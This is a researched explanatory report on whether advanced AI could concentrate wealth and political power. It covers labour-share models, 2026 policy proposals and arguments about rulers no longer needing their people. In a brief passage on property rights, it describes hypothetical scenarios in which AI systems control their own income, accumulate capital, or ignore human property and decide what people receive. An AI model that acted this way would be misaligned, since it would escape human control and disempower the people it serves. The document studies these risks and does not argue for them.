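# Advanced AI and the concentration of wealth and power: the evidence and the policy options

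## The claim and the concepts needed to judge it

Advanced artificial intelligence could make a small number of people very rich. Some economists, AI executives and campaigners fear that these people would then hold political power that nobody else could check. They argue that when software and robots do work that people now do for wages, the money that employers once paid to workers goes to whoever owns the machines and programs. The owners could use that money to buy political influence, while governments, which have so far needed the labour and taxes of their populations, would need them less.

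Written out, the claim is a chain of five steps:

1. Companies that build or use AI earn very large profits.
2. Income moves from labour to capital, that is, from people who work to people who own things.
3. Few people own that capital.
4. Wealth and automation give those few people political power.
5. The position becomes hard to reverse.

The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, reaches the second step without assuming that AI replaces any workers. Data centres absorb vast investment and employ very few people. Money spent on them is not spent on housing or factories, which need far more workers, so demand for labour falls. Krugman expects slower wage growth as a result, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. He thinks the shift also feeds what he calls oligarchy, because a small class of extremely wealthy people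 stands well apart from other owners of capital.

Two main arguments support the political steps. The first, made by Rose Hadshar in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that large undertakings need large numbers of willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with an AI workforce would have far fewer people to win over. The second argument concerns bargaining power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the whole population, and that citizens lose their leverage if that need disappears. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that stands to earn some of the profits in question. On reversal, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues briefly that once most income comes from capital and land, people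 who own neither will find it increasingly hard to regain influence by working.

Any of the steps can fail even if the others happen. Competition might turn AI into a cheap commodity that earns its makers little, yet wages could still shrink as a share of income as firms replaced clerks with AI. AI companies could make fortunes while people remained indispensable for some important work, in which case wages might rise. A public fund could hold much of the stock. Courts, elections and rival companies could keep very rich owners in check, and a later government could tax the fortunes away. Political power could also concentrate without any fall in wages, for instance if a few officials controlled an automated army. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance.

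### Income, wealth, power and the other terms

Income is the money someone receives over a period, such as a month's salary. Wealth is the value of what someone owns at a given moment, minus debts. Power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people. A young surgeon with student loans may have a high income but no wealth, while a retired farmer may own valuable land but have a low income. An official who grants building permits may have neither a high income nor wealth, but still has the power to stop other people from building.

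In the US, wealth is more concentrated than income. The highest-earning fifth of households took 52 percent of all income in 2024, according to the 2026 speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* by Michael Barr, a board member of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The richest tenth hold 59 percent of wealth, and the poorest half hold less than 3 percent. There is no comparable statistic for power. Power concentration means that a small group gains the ability to make major public decisions without effective checks by others. The world is still some way from that, since no company earns even 1 percent of world output, as Hadshar notes.

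The **labour share** is the part of national income that people receive for working, and the **capital share** is the part that owners receive for what they own. If a bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $65,000 of it goes to the bakers, its labour share is 65 percent. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the capital share in developed economies has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

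Whether the capital share rises depends largely on whether machines and people are **complements** or **substitutes**. Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. In Trammell's example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but an extra pair of hands is valuable when there are unused hammers. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as a dishwasher replaces a person washing dishes. A single technology can be both a complement and a substitute for labor. Barr observes that spreadsheets took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping and also made accountants more productive. Where complements dominate, accumulating capital tends to raise wages, which counteracts a rise in the capital share, but this correction stops if machines can replace people everywhere.

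The **Gini coefficient** summarises a distribution as one number, from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For income, it is the average gap between two people drawn at random, where the same person can be drawn twice, divided by twice the average income. For two flatmates who earn $25,000 and $75,000, the average gap is $25,000 and twice the average income is $100,000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.25. Trammell gives 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for US wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national figure for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. These figures are behind much of the worry about the second step, because if nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would come to resemble that of wealth, or of shares.

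The **normal return** is the profit needed to attract an investment. **Rent**, which here doesn't mean payment for property, is any profit above that. Suppose a woman puts $100,000 into a café and could have earned $7,000 a year elsewhere at similar risk. The café is worth opening only if it makes about $7,000 a year in profit. If hers is the only café in an airport terminal and it makes $40,000, the other $33,000 is rent. An AI company with enormous sales may earn no rent if the money only covers a normal return to its investors and its **compute**, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run its models. The distinction also matters for taxation, because a government can take part of a rent and still leave the investor a reason to invest.

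**Transformative AI**, in the strict sense, means AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, so that production no longer needs human labour. An insurance company with such AI would need no claims handlers, managers or cleaners. Looser definitions are common. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) uses Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, over a much shorter time. It also mentions a benchmark of 30 percent annual growth in output. An economy could pass that benchmark while still employing many people, so people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive sometimes only mean different things by it.

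### Taxing afterwards or owning beforehand

There are two kinds of remedy for the second and third steps. Redistribution taxes some of the income after the market distributes it, then pays out the revenue. The alternative is to spread ownership, so that more people receive the income in the first place.

Suppose one landlord owns a block of twenty flats. The city could tax the landlord's rental income and send each tenant a cheque, or the tenants could own the building jointly. They might end up with the same money either way. But if they receive cheques, the landlord still decides whether to mend the roof, and the next city council can stop the payments. If they own the building, they make the decision about the roof themselves. They can also sell their shares, and if enough of them sell to the same buyer, the building will have one landlord again.

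The best-known redistribution scheme in AI policy is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every member of a society. Governments could finance it from general taxes or from a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models based on the amount of text or other output processed. Universal basic capital instead gives every person a share in productive assets such as AI companies. The advocacy site ZNetwork reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state in May 2026 to explore that idea. Trammell favours steep taxes on capital itself and argues that only redistributing capital, as opposed to income, keeps power widely distributed. The difference matters less to someone who worries mainly about poverty than to someone who worries about the fourth step.

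### From Piketty to the 2026 campaigns

Much of the present argument goes back to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which the economist Thomas Piketty published in 2013. He argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute strongly or a shock such as a large war intervenes. Many economists replied that he was wrong about the past, because labour and capital had been complements. Trammell accepts this criticism but thinks advanced AI will make Piketty right about the future.

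Economists turned to AI itself a few years later. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research network, held its first conference on the subject in 2017. That December, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) described two ways AI can lead to inequality: innovators earn rents, and new technology changes what workers and owners of capital can charge. They judged AI more likely to substitute for labour than to complement it, and called income distribution the main economic challenge it poses. They left politics outside the paper's scope, so their analysis covers roughly the first three steps of the chain. By 2025 economists had widened the agenda, and Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal listed decision-making power alongside income distribution among nine "Grand Challenges" in *A Research Agenda for the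 Economics of Transformative AI*.

People closer to the industry suggested remedies. At the turn of 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed the windfall clause, which *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines as a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed the entrenchment of existing inequalities among the technology's risks.

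The subject entered US national politics in 2026. In January, Amodei's essay called for progressive taxation, and in April OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* describes these ideas as attempts to defuse a populist revolt. It also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted new taxes on wealth and on data centres, and that Californian unions were collecting signatures for a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that in June Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of a bill for a national fund that AI companies would finance and that would pay dividends. Under the bill, the public would hold half of each major AI company, a portfolio of about $7 trillion.

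Support did not follow party lines. President Donald Trump told reporters the same month that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). Newsom opposed the billionaire tax. Cameron, a blogger who opposed both Trump and Sanders on this point, objected that technology companies differ too much from the industries behind the public funds of Norway and Alaska (*Silicon Valley Socialism*, 2026). By October Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, 2026).

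### Insiders and people without a stake

Regulators, journalists and voters can check a powerful company only if they learn about dangers or quiet transfers of control inside it. AI companies know a great deal about their systems that they do not publish, and the signatories of the 2024 letter argued that employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. Whistleblowers, insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to managers, an authority or the public, therefore matter in the fourth and fifth steps. Retaliation, meaning punishment such as dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of shares, can stop them from reporting. As the profits of the first step raise the value of the shares, employees have more to lose by speaking out.

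The subject also includes people who lose from advanced AI and own none of the gains. According to Trammell, about 42 percent of Americans held no stocks in 2022. Some of them are presumably among the 7.2 million US workers, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, take the 7.2 million figure from research by Manning and Aguirre. That research also found that many highly exposed workers are well placed to adapt, so exposure alone is a poor guide to who needs protection.

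Data centres also burden the places where they are built. Opposition to them became a cross-party theme in the United States in 2026, as communities asked whether the economic benefits justify the burdens. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, welcome that debate but worry that it obscures the larger issue of the political and financial influence of the companies behind the data centres.

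A survey of experts found the same mismatch between those who bear the risks and those who can act on them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and they saw one another's reasons between rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for acting. It also put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10 percent for both power centralisation and inequality with unemployment, even with practical countermeasures. Those percentages are averages of the specialists' beliefs, and financial losses of $100 billion, a small amount relative to the world economy, counted as catastrophic. The rankings of vulnerability and responsibility do not depend on that threshold.

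### Which evidence bears on which step

Company accounts show whether AI firms earn large profits today, though it is harder to tell from them how much of that profit is rent. Evidence on the shift from labour to capital comes from national accounts, labour-market studies and economic models. The studies so far give the claim limited support. In July 2026 Barr saw little evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI, but some evidence that young people find it harder to enter certain occupations.

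Ownership is the best measured of the five steps, since household surveys and financial accounts record it directly. The top 20 percent of US earners own 87 percent of directly held shares and mutual funds, according to Fortune (2026). Evidence on political power comes from cases of companies and donors seeking influence, and from experiments on whether AI can change people's views. This evidence can show that a mechanism works at the scale researchers observed, but not how it would work with fortunes several times larger. The evidence on reversal is limited to history and theory, and historical elites all depended on other people's labour.

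No study can observe an economy with transformative AI, because no such economy exists. At a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting at Stanford in September 2025, the organisers told economists to assume that the technology had arrived and work out what would follow in their own fields. The models in the resulting volume are deductions from that assumption. Statistics may also lag behind events. Agrawal and colleagues report that two of the contributors, Coyle and Poquiz, warn that measures of national output miss much of what AI changes, including free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

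## Economic models of automation and inequality

Economists have used formal models to study the second step of the chain, the shift of income from labour to capital. They disagree mostly about how easily machines can replace people, and in how much of the economy.

The models start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of its inputs. A common choice is the function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For capital K and labour L, it is:

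Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. Capital and labour count as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. If firms pay for each input what one more unit of it would add to output, the capital share is a·(K/Y)^ρ.

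### Ten times as much capital

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which a third goes to owners of capital and two thirds to workers. The number of workers stays the same while the stock of capital grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With all quantities starting at 1, output becomes 1 ÷ (1/3 × 1/10 + 2/3), or about 1.43. The capital share falls to 1/3 × 1.43/10, or about 5 percent. Other elasticities give very different results:

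| Elasticity | Output | Income of capital owners | Income of workers | Capital share | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 33 | 67 | 33% | – |
| 0.5 | 143 | 7 | 136 | 5% | +104% |
| 1 | 215 | 72 | 144 | 33% | +115% |
| 2 | 296 | 181 | 115 | 61% | +72% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 400 | 333 | 67 | 83% | 0% |

If the number of machines grows tenfold and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, the owners earn about 80 percent less from their machines because there are too few people to operate them all. The wage roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 2, labour's share of income drops from 67 to 39 percent, but each worker earns 72 percent more. Even when machines are perfect substitutes for people, the wage stays the same while output quadruples, and all of the gain goes to the owners.

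A falling labour share therefore does not necessarily mean falling wages. *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of a more detailed model, in which policy can influence wages and labour shares largely independently of each other.

### What makes wages fall

The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it falls only if the labour share shrinks faster than output per worker grows. That cannot happen in the example, because technology stays the same, and extra capital alone never lowers the wage as long as doubling both inputs doubles output.

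New technology can lower the average wage. If automation cut the labour share of income from two thirds to a half, output per worker would have to rise by a third to keep the average wage constant. Some automation brings much smaller gains. A parcel company that replaces sorters earning $20 an hour with machines costing $19.50 an hour saves 50 cents for each hour of work replaced. That saving creates little new demand for labour, and the former sorters compete with other workers for jobs.

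Pay in an occupation also depends on how much of the job machines take over. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and automating even 75 percent of a job can raise pay by making the remaining tasks more valuable. Pay falls when a machine takes over the whole job, as a self-driving car does with the Uber driver's.

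Wages can also fall if production needs another scarce input. If data centres bid up the price of electricity, a bakery has less money left to pay its bakers, even if no machine can bake as they do.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel argue that the economy has so far resembled the row of the table with an elasticity of 0.5, and that AI will move it to the bottom rows. Their evidence about the past includes a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the US. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input.

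Piketty thought capital and labour were already substitutes, based on evidence from Britain and France. In the middle of the 20th century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses in a study that corrects for depreciation and price changes and excludes housing.

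They compare the past to a desert in which a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. If the owners all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that their combined income drops, and everyone else benefits from cheaper water.

The second step in the argument is that full automation stops this fall in price. Robots that can run a factory and build more robots don't need people to operate them, so they stay useful as they multiply. Their owners' share of income then rises towards 100 percent.

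Since few people own much capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth, and probably more so. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation.

If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle over generations at a very high level, with an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. But the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, as Piketty stressed. One reason for the higher returns is that shares in young, fast-growing companies are often available only to founders, early employees and large investors. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 8 percent a year and reinvests all of it. Another has $100,000, earns 5 percent and spends three fifths of those earnings. Over fifty years, the first family goes from 100 times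 as rich as the second to about 1,700 times as rich.

In the past, the second family could also catch up by working, and new entrepreneurs regularly overtook the heirs of old ones. Trammell and Patel expect both to end when AI does the work and founds the companies.

This last step is less certain than the others. Trammell and Patel say that AI could make it easier to value private companies or to pool small savings, which would narrow the gap in returns. If small investors also saved at the same rate as large ones, inequality would stay very high but stop growing.

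### Why the income might go to chips rather than software

A model with only capital and labour cannot show which owners gain, because it counts both AI software and data centres simply as capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates them by nesting one constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function inside another. The inner function combines the instructions supplied by human cognitive work and AI software. The outer function combines those instructions with physical capital (buildings, machines, robots and compute). Instructions and physical capital are always complements, since lifting a load, for example, takes both a crane and an operator. People and software can be either complements or substitutes, depending on the scenario.

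In the first scenario, AI remains a tool. A lawyer with better software drafts contracts faster, but the software can't handle a case alone. As software becomes abundant, the lawyer's time limits how much the office can do. AI software's share of income rises at first and then falls towards zero, leaving income to be divided between physical capital and people. Inequality also rises at first, then declines towards its pre-AI level.

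In the second scenario, AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. People move into the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid. Output grows much more than in the first scenario, and the period of high AI income and high inequality may last longer, but income shares end up the same.

In the third scenario, transformative AI, software can do every essential task. Human labor no longer limits production, and labor's share of income tends to zero. Software's share eventually tends to zero too, and physical capital's share tends to 100 percent.

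This is because software is easy to copy. Once someone has trained a model that can operate a warehouse, a second copy costs almost nothing, but it is useless without a second set of robots and chips. This works as in the table's row for an elasticity of 0.5, with software in place of capital and hardware in place of labour. As software multiplies, its share of income falls and the share going to hardware, which remains scarce, rises. Before that happens, AI companies may earn a great deal. Growiec and colleagues expect that the software share may rise sharply for a time, and that inequality may overshoot because even fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general.

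The result requires software to outgrow hardware indefinitely. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that capital and instructions grow at the same rate in the long run, and if that were exactly true, their CES formula would keep both shares constant. They also deliberately leave out market power. A company with the only AI model good enough to run a warehouse could limit the number of copies and charge a high price for each. The software share would then stay high until a competitor caught up.

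### Tasks that only people can do

In the first two of these scenarios, wages hold up because of **Baumol's cost disease**. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend more on the things machines can't make, and the prices of those things rise. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as a barber a century ago but earns far more, because otherwise barbers would leave for better-paid jobs. If AI did everything except care for small children, nursery teachers' wages could rise enormously.

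*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models economic growth with production divided into many tasks. A machine can fully replace a person in any task where it is cheaper, but the tasks themselves are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Slow tasks, which the paper calls weak links, therefore limit total output, just as one slow waiter limits how many people a restaurant can serve, however fast its cooks are. This means machines can be perfect substitutes for people in one task and still complement them in the economy as a whole.

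They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs and the elasticity is σ, output grows by the factor (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 percent. They roughly assume that cognitive work makes up about a third. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, raise it by 50 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and more than triple it if the elasticity is 0.75. The conclusion that AI will bring modest growth therefore depends heavily on the elasticity.

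Jones and Tonetti then model automation that spreads and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

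The capital share of income depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do all tasks, the capital share rises to 100 percent. If people are always necessary for 3 percent of tasks, it falls to zero, because machines become so abundant that almost all income goes to the people doing the remaining work. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks forever without reaching zero, and the capital share stays at about 36 percent. In the slower simulation, growth is indistinguishable across the three cases for the next 75 years, so several decades of ordinary growth would not show that workers' share of income is safe.

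The historical data behind the simulations are weak. To measure automation since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this a heroic measurement. From it they infer that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Critics also dispute the speed of future automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

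The bottleneck argument also applies more to average wages than to any particular worker's wage. It holds for everyone only if people can move into the tasks that remain. If those are nursing and electrical work, a 55-year-old accountant may not be able to do either, and would have to work for what it costs to have a machine do the accounts. Electricians might meanwhile become rich, and inequality among workers would then grow even if the labour share stayed stable.

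### Wages when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages if no bottleneck is left for people. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit and that the world has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do any kind of work with some finite amount of compute. AGI in this sense falls short of transformative AI, because compute may be too scarce or expensive for machines to do everything.

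Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must increase for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including theatre, hospitality or academic economics, can stay at the same level forever without limiting growth. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because otherwise machines would produce ever more of some essential things while people produced a fixed amount of others. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

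From then on, output is proportional to the total amount of compute, with each worker counted as the amount of compute needed to replace them. Suppose that a unit of compute adds $1 of output an hour and that replacing a nurse takes 40 units. The nurse earns $40 an hour, because employing the nurse frees 40 units for other uses, and no hospital will pay more. If replacing all workers would take 1,000 units and there are 1,000 units of actual compute, labour receives half of all income. When compute has grown to 100,000 units, the nurse still earns $40 an hour, but labour's share of income has fallen to about 1 percent.

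People doing supplementary work also can't earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because above that wage it would be worth automating their work. Wages therefore stay positive but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them moved to a separate zone and worked exactly as people did before AGI, they would produce output worth their old wages. If that were more than they contribute in the AGI economy, a competitive economy would already be organised that way.

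The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. People in the separate zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the data centres for them. The result also concerns total wages, so translators may lose while plumbers gain. If a shortage of compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly during the transition. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm is used immediately, wages can jump up or down. Workers lose a large wage premium as soon as machines can do the last task that only those workers could do.

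The labour share reaches zero only in the very long run. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers, so compute would have to double about 16 times to match them. Growiec and colleagues report that the compute companies use for frontier AI models doubles every six months. If all computing power grew at that rate, matching human brains would take about eight years.

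### Robots building robots

Restrepo assumes that compute grows forever, and Trammell and Patel assume the same of robots. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions whether people would keep investing enough to sustain that growth. He argues that people invest only if the return covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent a year they require for waiting. If returns fall below that total, the capital stock stops growing. The capital share of income might then rise from 30 percent to 70 or 80 percent and stay there.

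The same progress that lets machines replace people also makes older machines obsolete. An AI chip might lose 5 percent of its value each year to physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent to the arrival of better chips. If an investment loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors require a 3 percent return, it must earn 33 percent a year, no matter how much capital already exists.

Albrecht finds that "robots building robots" can mean at least four things: machines that need fewer workers, machines that avoid shortages of other inputs such as energy, cheaper production of machines, or machines that owners can easily move to where returns are highest. Each makes unlimited growth more likely without guaranteeing it. A return of 33 percent would require a robot factory to produce the value of a second factory about every three years, after paying for its materials and energy. These models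 don't show whether a factory could do this, which is an engineering question.

Trammell and Patel agree that capital will depreciate faster, but they expect returns many times higher than 5 percent. Obsolescence is also a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a chip loses value when the same money buys a better one. Total computing capacity can therefore keep growing while old chips become worthless. Shortages of land and materials are a more serious limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more of either. Natural resources now receive about 5 percent of world income, and Trammell and Patel think this share could stay low for a long time before eventually rising towards 100 percent. That would stop the growth of capital, but the income would go to landowners rather than workers.

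Albrecht writes that if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, labour would become worthless no matter how much capital existed. The models contradict this. In the last row of the table, and in Restrepo's model, workers still earn what the machines that could replace them would cost. Albrecht's main point still holds, because a rising capital share doesn't have to reach 100 percent and economies might spend a long time at intermediate levels. But stopping short of 100 percent makes less difference to inequality than it sounds, since a capital share of 70 percent would already be about twice the historical level.

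### Human-made services and cheaper goods

Jones suggests that we may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as music and sports. Many people, for example, would rather watch a human football team than a robot one. If consumers always spent a fifth of their income on such experiences, workers would receive roughly a fifth of consumer spending, however good robots became.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable in most jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Enough compute could make up for what the machine lacks. This seems plausible for therapy and medical diagnosis, where patients want to get better, but less convincing for sports, because a race between people is no less interesting when a machine is faster.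 If people would reject a machine at any price for some kinds of work, Restrepo's first assumption fails for that work, and his limit on wages doesn't hold there.

*Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes another answer from Patel, who doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold up the construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures all of a star's energy. The owners of robots could reinvest most of their income in more robots, and then even a strong taste for human waiters would affect only the small part they consume. The labour share thus depends on how much the richest people consume and what they buy.

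Another objection is that competition will pass the gains on to everyone through lower prices. The investor Garry Tan argued this against Trammell and Patel, preferring open markets to redistribution. Competition does reduce rents, and lower prices would help anyone who still has a wage, a pension or savings. But Restrepo's model assumes perfect competition, and labour's share of income still goes to zero. Mowshowitz replies to Tan that if labour income drops to zero, people without enough capital will starve however low prices go. That would follow if wages reached zero or fell below the cost of food. In Restrepo's model wages stay positive, so competition might keep workers comfortable while owners of capital became vastly richer.

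### The assumption that property survives

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but his deeper complaint is that they leave several of those premises unstated. In his reading, they assume that people will survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it even though AI is far more intelligent, and that everyone, including the AI systems, will respect private property at any scale. He thinks it is unwise to expect present property rights to last in such a world.

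Even if property rights survived, people might not keep their property. If the law allowed AI systems to own capital, the ones that invested best and spent least would gain on human owners, just as the richer family gained on the poorer one. Mowshowitz expects that a government that still answered to voters would redistribute or confiscate the largest fortunes long before they became unlimited.

Trammell and Patel present their essay as an exploration of what follows from certain assumptions, so this objection applies to using it as a forecast. Growiec and colleagues address the problem directly. In one of their further scenarios, AI systems control their own income and buy physical capital, and their economy grows until the human one is a tiny part of the total. Inequality among people may then fall again, because they all depend on the same stagnant human economy. In another scenario, AI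 systems ignore human property and decide what, if anything, people receive.

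## Theoretical arguments that AI wealth could become political power

A rising capital share would make the owners of AI richer, but it would not by itself let them ignore a court or overrule an election, so the fourth step of the chain needs further arguments. Some writers expect governments to stop serving people they no longer need. Others fear that a small group could use AI to seize a government, or that very rich companies could run a country while its elections continued as usual.

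### How much concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get the outcome one wants even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. For example, a billionaire who swings one election with AI-written advertising meets only the first condition, and a dictator who rules most of the world through AI surveillance but falls when the army rebels does not meet the third.

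Stead and Hobbs give no number for the size of the group. Hadshar has in mind a small number of people who make all the important decisions about the future. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing Hadshar's article, some people worry mainly about one or a few rulers, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands. Under a working definition that combines these views, power is extremely concentrated when at most a few thousand people make the major public decisions and the rest of the population cannot block those decisions or remove the people who make them.

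No country accounts for more than a quarter of world output today, according to Hadshar. The largest company's revenue equals less than 1 percent of world output, and even that overstates its economic weight, because much of the revenue goes to suppliers.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed version of what one might call the dependence argument. For states, it runs roughly as follows:

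1. All states, including dictatorships, depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials.
2. This dependence is a large part of the reason why states serve people's interests. Elections and laws are only the visible part.
3. AI could generate most of the tax revenue and do most of the work of soldiers and officials.
4. States will use AI in this way, because those that refuse will fall behind those that don't.
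5. States will therefore have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to make them.

The evidence for the first two premises is historical. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A government that wants educated workers builds schools, and one that wants motivated conscripts has a reason to extend the vote. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. Soldiers and officials also have consciences and relatives, so a government that treats the population too badly risks their disobedience.

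Kulveit and colleagues think that people in general, including the rich, could lose influence to AI systems without anybody planning it. People might remain prosperous but have little influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The owners of AI could likewise lose power during a period of rapid growth, even if they start it with great wealth.

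Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about investment. Governments pay for schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens repay the cost in taxes. If AI companies supplied the revenue instead, educating a child would bring in no tax revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average member's revenue in 2022.

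The dependence argument concerns why powerful people respect elections at all. One objection to it is that pensioners and unemployed people produce little, yet they vote, and democratic governments look after them. This shows that votes have some influence even when the voters don't work. But today's pensioners live in countries that still need workers, where a government that cancelled an election would risk a general strike. Their treatment therefore doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone produced as little as they do.

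### What oil states show

No state has ever functioned without its people's work, but **rentier states**, which live mainly off a resource such as oil, come closest. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in 1987. A government that doesn't tax people gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Drago and Laine took their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

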